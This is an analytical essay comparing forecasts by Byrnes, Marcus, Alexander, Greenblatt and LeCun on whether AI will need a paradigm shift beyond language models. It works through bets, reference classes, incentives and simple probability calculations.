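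Greenblatt doubts that the change would be so sudden. He argues that researchers would build a poor version of the new method first, and could get useful results sooner by combining it with language models or training it partly by imitation. He also points out that computers took many years to pass through the range of human ability in chess and Go. In his scenario, the first useful systems would still contain a pretrained transformer, so the change would probably count as an extension for some time.

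The existence of the brain is good evidence that another method is possible, but it doesn't show when anyone will find it or that language models will fail. Byrnes asserts in the post that they will fail, without arguing for it. His claim about a ceiling has held up poorly in mathematics. A reader objected in 2025 that reinforcement learning with a proof checker could teach a model things that no person knew, since the checker can reward a correct proof of an open problem. In 2026 AI systems did prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Byrnes still argues, in a 2026 post titled *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, that imitation supplies most of what models can do. One reason, as a reader of that post summarizes it, is that a model learns something from every token it imitates, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens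 to teach it anything new. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, also from 2026, he still expects a qualitatively different next generation of AI.

### The bets between Marcus and Alexander

The clearest numerical disagreement dates from June 2022, when Alexander gave probabilities for five statements in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) and Marcus answered with his own. They agreed on the first, that someone would release a much better deep-learning language model before 2030, to which Alexander gave 97%. Marcus objected to the wording of the second and third and accepted the last two as bets. *Gary Marcus*, a third-party archive of passages from Alexander's blog, records both men's figures.

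| Statement | Marcus | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches AGI without any paradigm shift | 10% | 40% |
| AI reaches AGI without explicit symbol manipulation | 20% | 66% |

If every symbolic system counted as a paradigm shift, a necessary shift would have an 89% chance (80/90) of being symbolic by Marcus's figures and a 57% chance (34/60) by Alexander's. So they disagreed about the kind of shift as well as the need for one. Marcus admitted that he could be right about the need for a shift and wrong about what would replace the current paradigm.

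A bet on the first statement should have appealed to both men. Suppose Marcus pays $75 if AI reaches AGI without a shift, and Alexander pays $25 if it needs one. By their own estimates, Marcus would expect to gain 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 75 = $15, and Alexander 0.4 × 75 − 0.6 × 25 = $15. But neither could collect until AGI existed, and they would then have to agree on what counts as a shift.

Marcus would count a language model combined with a symbolic memory as a shift, so by his definition one might already have happened. The agents that wrote confirmed rules to files in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest come close to this description. Under the criteria proposed earlier, they are extensions of the current paradigm, because a pretrained transformer writes the rules and does most of the computing.

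Alexander's bet with a reader called Vitor was much easier to settle because it named a date and a test. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an image generator could get three of five odd scenes exactly right in at least one of ten attempts each. One scene was an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. He declared victory after three months, Marcus replied that five examples proved little, and Alexander later claimed in a second post that he had "really" won. Such bets help little here, because a model can draw the fox correctly whether or not AGI needs a new paradigm.

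### A shift that AI needs and a shift that happens

Most of the famous probabilities are estimates of whether AI needs a new paradigm. Marcus's 90% can't be used to date a shift, because AI might need a new method and go without it for decades. A shift can also happen without being necessary, if a new method does the same work and costs less. David Silver raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 for a company that will train systems without human data. He also wrote that generative language models and other forms of AI "will succeed in my absence", so his work on a different paradigm doesn't imply that he expects the present one to fail.

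Forecasts that assume the arrival of AGI need a further step before they say anything about a date. In *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026), published in June, Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines it as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Greenblatt's 65% leaves 35% for some other key paradigm if AGI comes before 2035. Combining his figure with Alexander's gives

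0.50 × 0.35 = 17.5%

as the chance that AGI arrives by about 2034 through something other than language models. The true chance of a shift by then must be higher, because a shift could also happen in the half of cases where AGI has not arrived. The two men define AGI differently, so the figure is rough. Still, it shows how someone can think that language models will probably be enough and also give a shift within eight years a substantial chance.

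Genewein and colleagues describe a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. They and Greenblatt may well expect the same systems, even though Greenblatt's 65% seems to conflict with that consensus. Genewein and colleagues count continual learning and longer memory as evolutions of the paradigm, and Greenblatt counts language models with large additions as language models.

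### Different pasts to compare with

Byrnes concedes that the most obvious reference class counts against his view, because technologies that could make someone very rich rarely have a sudden breakthrough that people could have made many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. To support his claim that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, he also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. AI systems might shorten such a wait, but Byrnes expects language models to be no more than useful tools in finding the next paradigm.

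Byrnes defends the short end of his range by comparing the next paradigm with language models, which went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. A critic in the comments on *Foom and doom 1* points instead to neuroscientists' long and unsuccessful search for the brain's central algorithm, and sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if language models fall short.

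Forecasts based on Lindy's law vary widely with the comparison chosen. The law gave a 53% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within ten years. But if the search for the brain's algorithm began around 1890, when biologists established that the brain consists of separate cells, it has lasted more than 130 years, and the law gives it only about a 7% chance of succeeding in the next ten. Another commenter replied that the earlier decades hardly count, because researchers lacked the computing power to test their ideas. Training a system with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Even so, this commenter did not think such reasons alone justified a chance of more than about 25% within ten years.

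### The same failures, read in different ways

LeCun's favourite anomaly is driving. He said in Seoul that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. Transformer's reporter needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Cars from the robotaxi company Waymo have driven more than 200 million miles, about 130,000 times as far. That ratio exaggerates the gap, because Waymo's cars were carrying passengers for much of that distance and did not need every mile to learn, but nobody disputes that people learn from far less experience.

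They disagree about whether the gap matters. LeCun thinks it shows that predicting words is the wrong foundation. Someone who expects AI to transform software and science first can accept the comparison and still expect transformers to stay dominant, because writing programs and proofs does not require being able to drive a car. According to Astral Codex Ten, the critics also disagree with each other. LeCun expects the first AGI to be a different kind of deep-learning system, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

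Laboratory evidence is also consistent with both readings. In 2022 researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Its internal activity came to represent the board, and it used this representation to choose moves, which shows that a model can learn the structure of a world from sequences alone. In a later study, a transformer learned to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York City, but its internal map contained impossible streets, so good predictions do not guarantee that a model has learned the underlying structure. Forecasters cannot tell from these studies which result will be typical of much larger models.

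The commenters under Byrnes's post disagreed in the same way about rival architectures. One noted that several designs, including Mamba, match the transformer without clearly beating it, and concluded that most progress comes from scale and little from architecture. Another replied that these designs might share a limit because they share an overall approach. The first view implies that a new architecture would change very little, while the second implies that a shift would require something much more different than any current candidate, and so might take longer.

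### Incentives on both sides

LeCun now leads a company whose value depends on his being right. Constantin reported in June 2026 that LeCun had warned of a "big bubble explosion" among AI companies. His own company had raised $1 billion without any plans to generate revenue. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that "world models" would be the next buzzword and that within six months every company would use the label to attract investors, which is a reason to give such labels little weight.

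The large developers have the opposite incentive, because they have committed enormous sums to computing centres designed for current methods and need investors to believe that scaling will continue to pay. Ruthenis thinks this pressure makes the companies believe their own publicity. But they also spend money in case they are wrong. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, to study new architectures.

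Forecasters have reputations at stake as well as money. Alexander once argued that Marcus would look wrong to the public even if he was mostly right, because if one of 50 predicted advances came true, people would remember it and forget the 49 that failed. A critic in this position has a reason to insist that every success confirms the original criticism, while a defender of scaling has a reason to treat every failure as temporary.

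An incentive does not prove that a forecast is wrong. LeCun argued for other methods for years at Meta, while Meta was spending heavily on language models, so his company cannot be the source of his opinion. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to pursue those methods. A wish to calm or frighten the public does not explain the forecasts either. LeCun and Byrnes agree that language models are the wrong route, but Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, records LeCun's confidence about the future, whereas Byrnes thinks that the next paradigm could easily kill everyone.

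Hassabis's estimate deserves somewhat more weight than most because he gives even odds that the current approach lacks something important, even though his company profits from it.

### One forecast, taken apart

A simple calculation can show where two forecasters part. Suppose both want the chance that a new paradigm will be dominant by 2035, and both consider only rivals that someone has invented by 2030:

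P(dominant by 2035) = P(a better rival exists by 2030) × P(companies adopt it by 2035, if it exists)

A cautious forecaster puts the two inputs at 25% and 50%, and a confident one puts them at 70% and 85%. Multiplying each forecaster's inputs gives final answers of 12.5% and about 60%. The table changes one input at a time.

| Forecast | Rival exists by 2030 | Adoption by 2035 if it exists | Result |
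|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Cautious, but expects a rival | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Cautious, but expects adoption | 25% | 85% | 21% |
| Confident | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| Cautious, but counts hybrids as a new paradigm | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The two forecasters disagree more about whether a rival paradigm exists than about whether it would be adopted. Their estimates differ by a factor of 2.8 on existence and 1.7 on adoption, which multiply to make the confident forecast 4.8 times the cautious one. With these inputs, they would learn most by discussing the evidence for particular rivals, such as scaling curves.

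The change of definition in the last row has the largest effect of any single change, raising the forecast from 12.5% to 50%. Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers already exist, so a forecaster who counts them can enter 100% without changing any belief about the technology.

Forecasters can also reach nearly the same number from opposite beliefs. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years begins in 2030, so he might put the chance of a rival by then at about 10%. He expects the new method to be overwhelmingly better, so he would probably put the chance of adoption near 95%. Multiplying the two gives 9.5%. Someone who thinks transformers will lead directly to AGI might put these chances at 20% and 50%, for a result of 10%. The two forecasts are almost identical for 2035 but would be far apart for 2050, so comparing them at a single date can hide the disagreement.

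### What evidence could settle

LeCun's forecast will be the easiest to check. If most leading AI systems still have a language model at their centre in January 2030, he will have been wrong about the date, though he could still be right about what comes next.

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Ruthenis expected language models not to "solve" mathematics, and warned that if they did, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. The proofs of 2026 come close to meeting that condition. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a forum post from October 2025, separates success in mathematics from the time to a better paradigm. It also asks whether language models could automate research on themselves even if they can never become AGI. These distinctions are useful because the proofs have largely answered the question about mathematics but not the other two.

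Byrnes claims that language models will never carry out certain projects alone, such as founding a company and building it to $1 billion a year in revenue. One success would refute him, but failure would be less decisive because a defender of scaling can always ask for more time. A commenter on his post suggested a deadline of about 2030 to 2032, when growth in computing power must slow and new text will be scarce. If language models have not fully automated AI research by then, a new paradigm is probably necessary.

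Suppose one person gives a 65% chance that language models are capable of such automation and another gives 5%, and both agree that, if they are capable, there is a 70% chance they will manage it by the end of 2032. If they succeed, both people must move to 100%. If they do not, Bayes' rule moves the first to

(0.65 × 0.30) / (0.65 × 0.30 + 0.35) = 36%

and the second to about 2%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 34. Six years of failure would therefore leave more than half of the disagreement in place, and the person who began at 65% would be entitled to go on thinking that language models had a reasonable chance.

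Experiments can't settle which definition is right, but forecasters can simply agree on one in writing. Experiments can do little to settle the choice of reference class either. Forecasters won't know whether the next paradigm resembles the transformer, which appeared quickly in a busy field, or the brain's algorithm, which scientists have failed to find for more than a century, until someone finds it.
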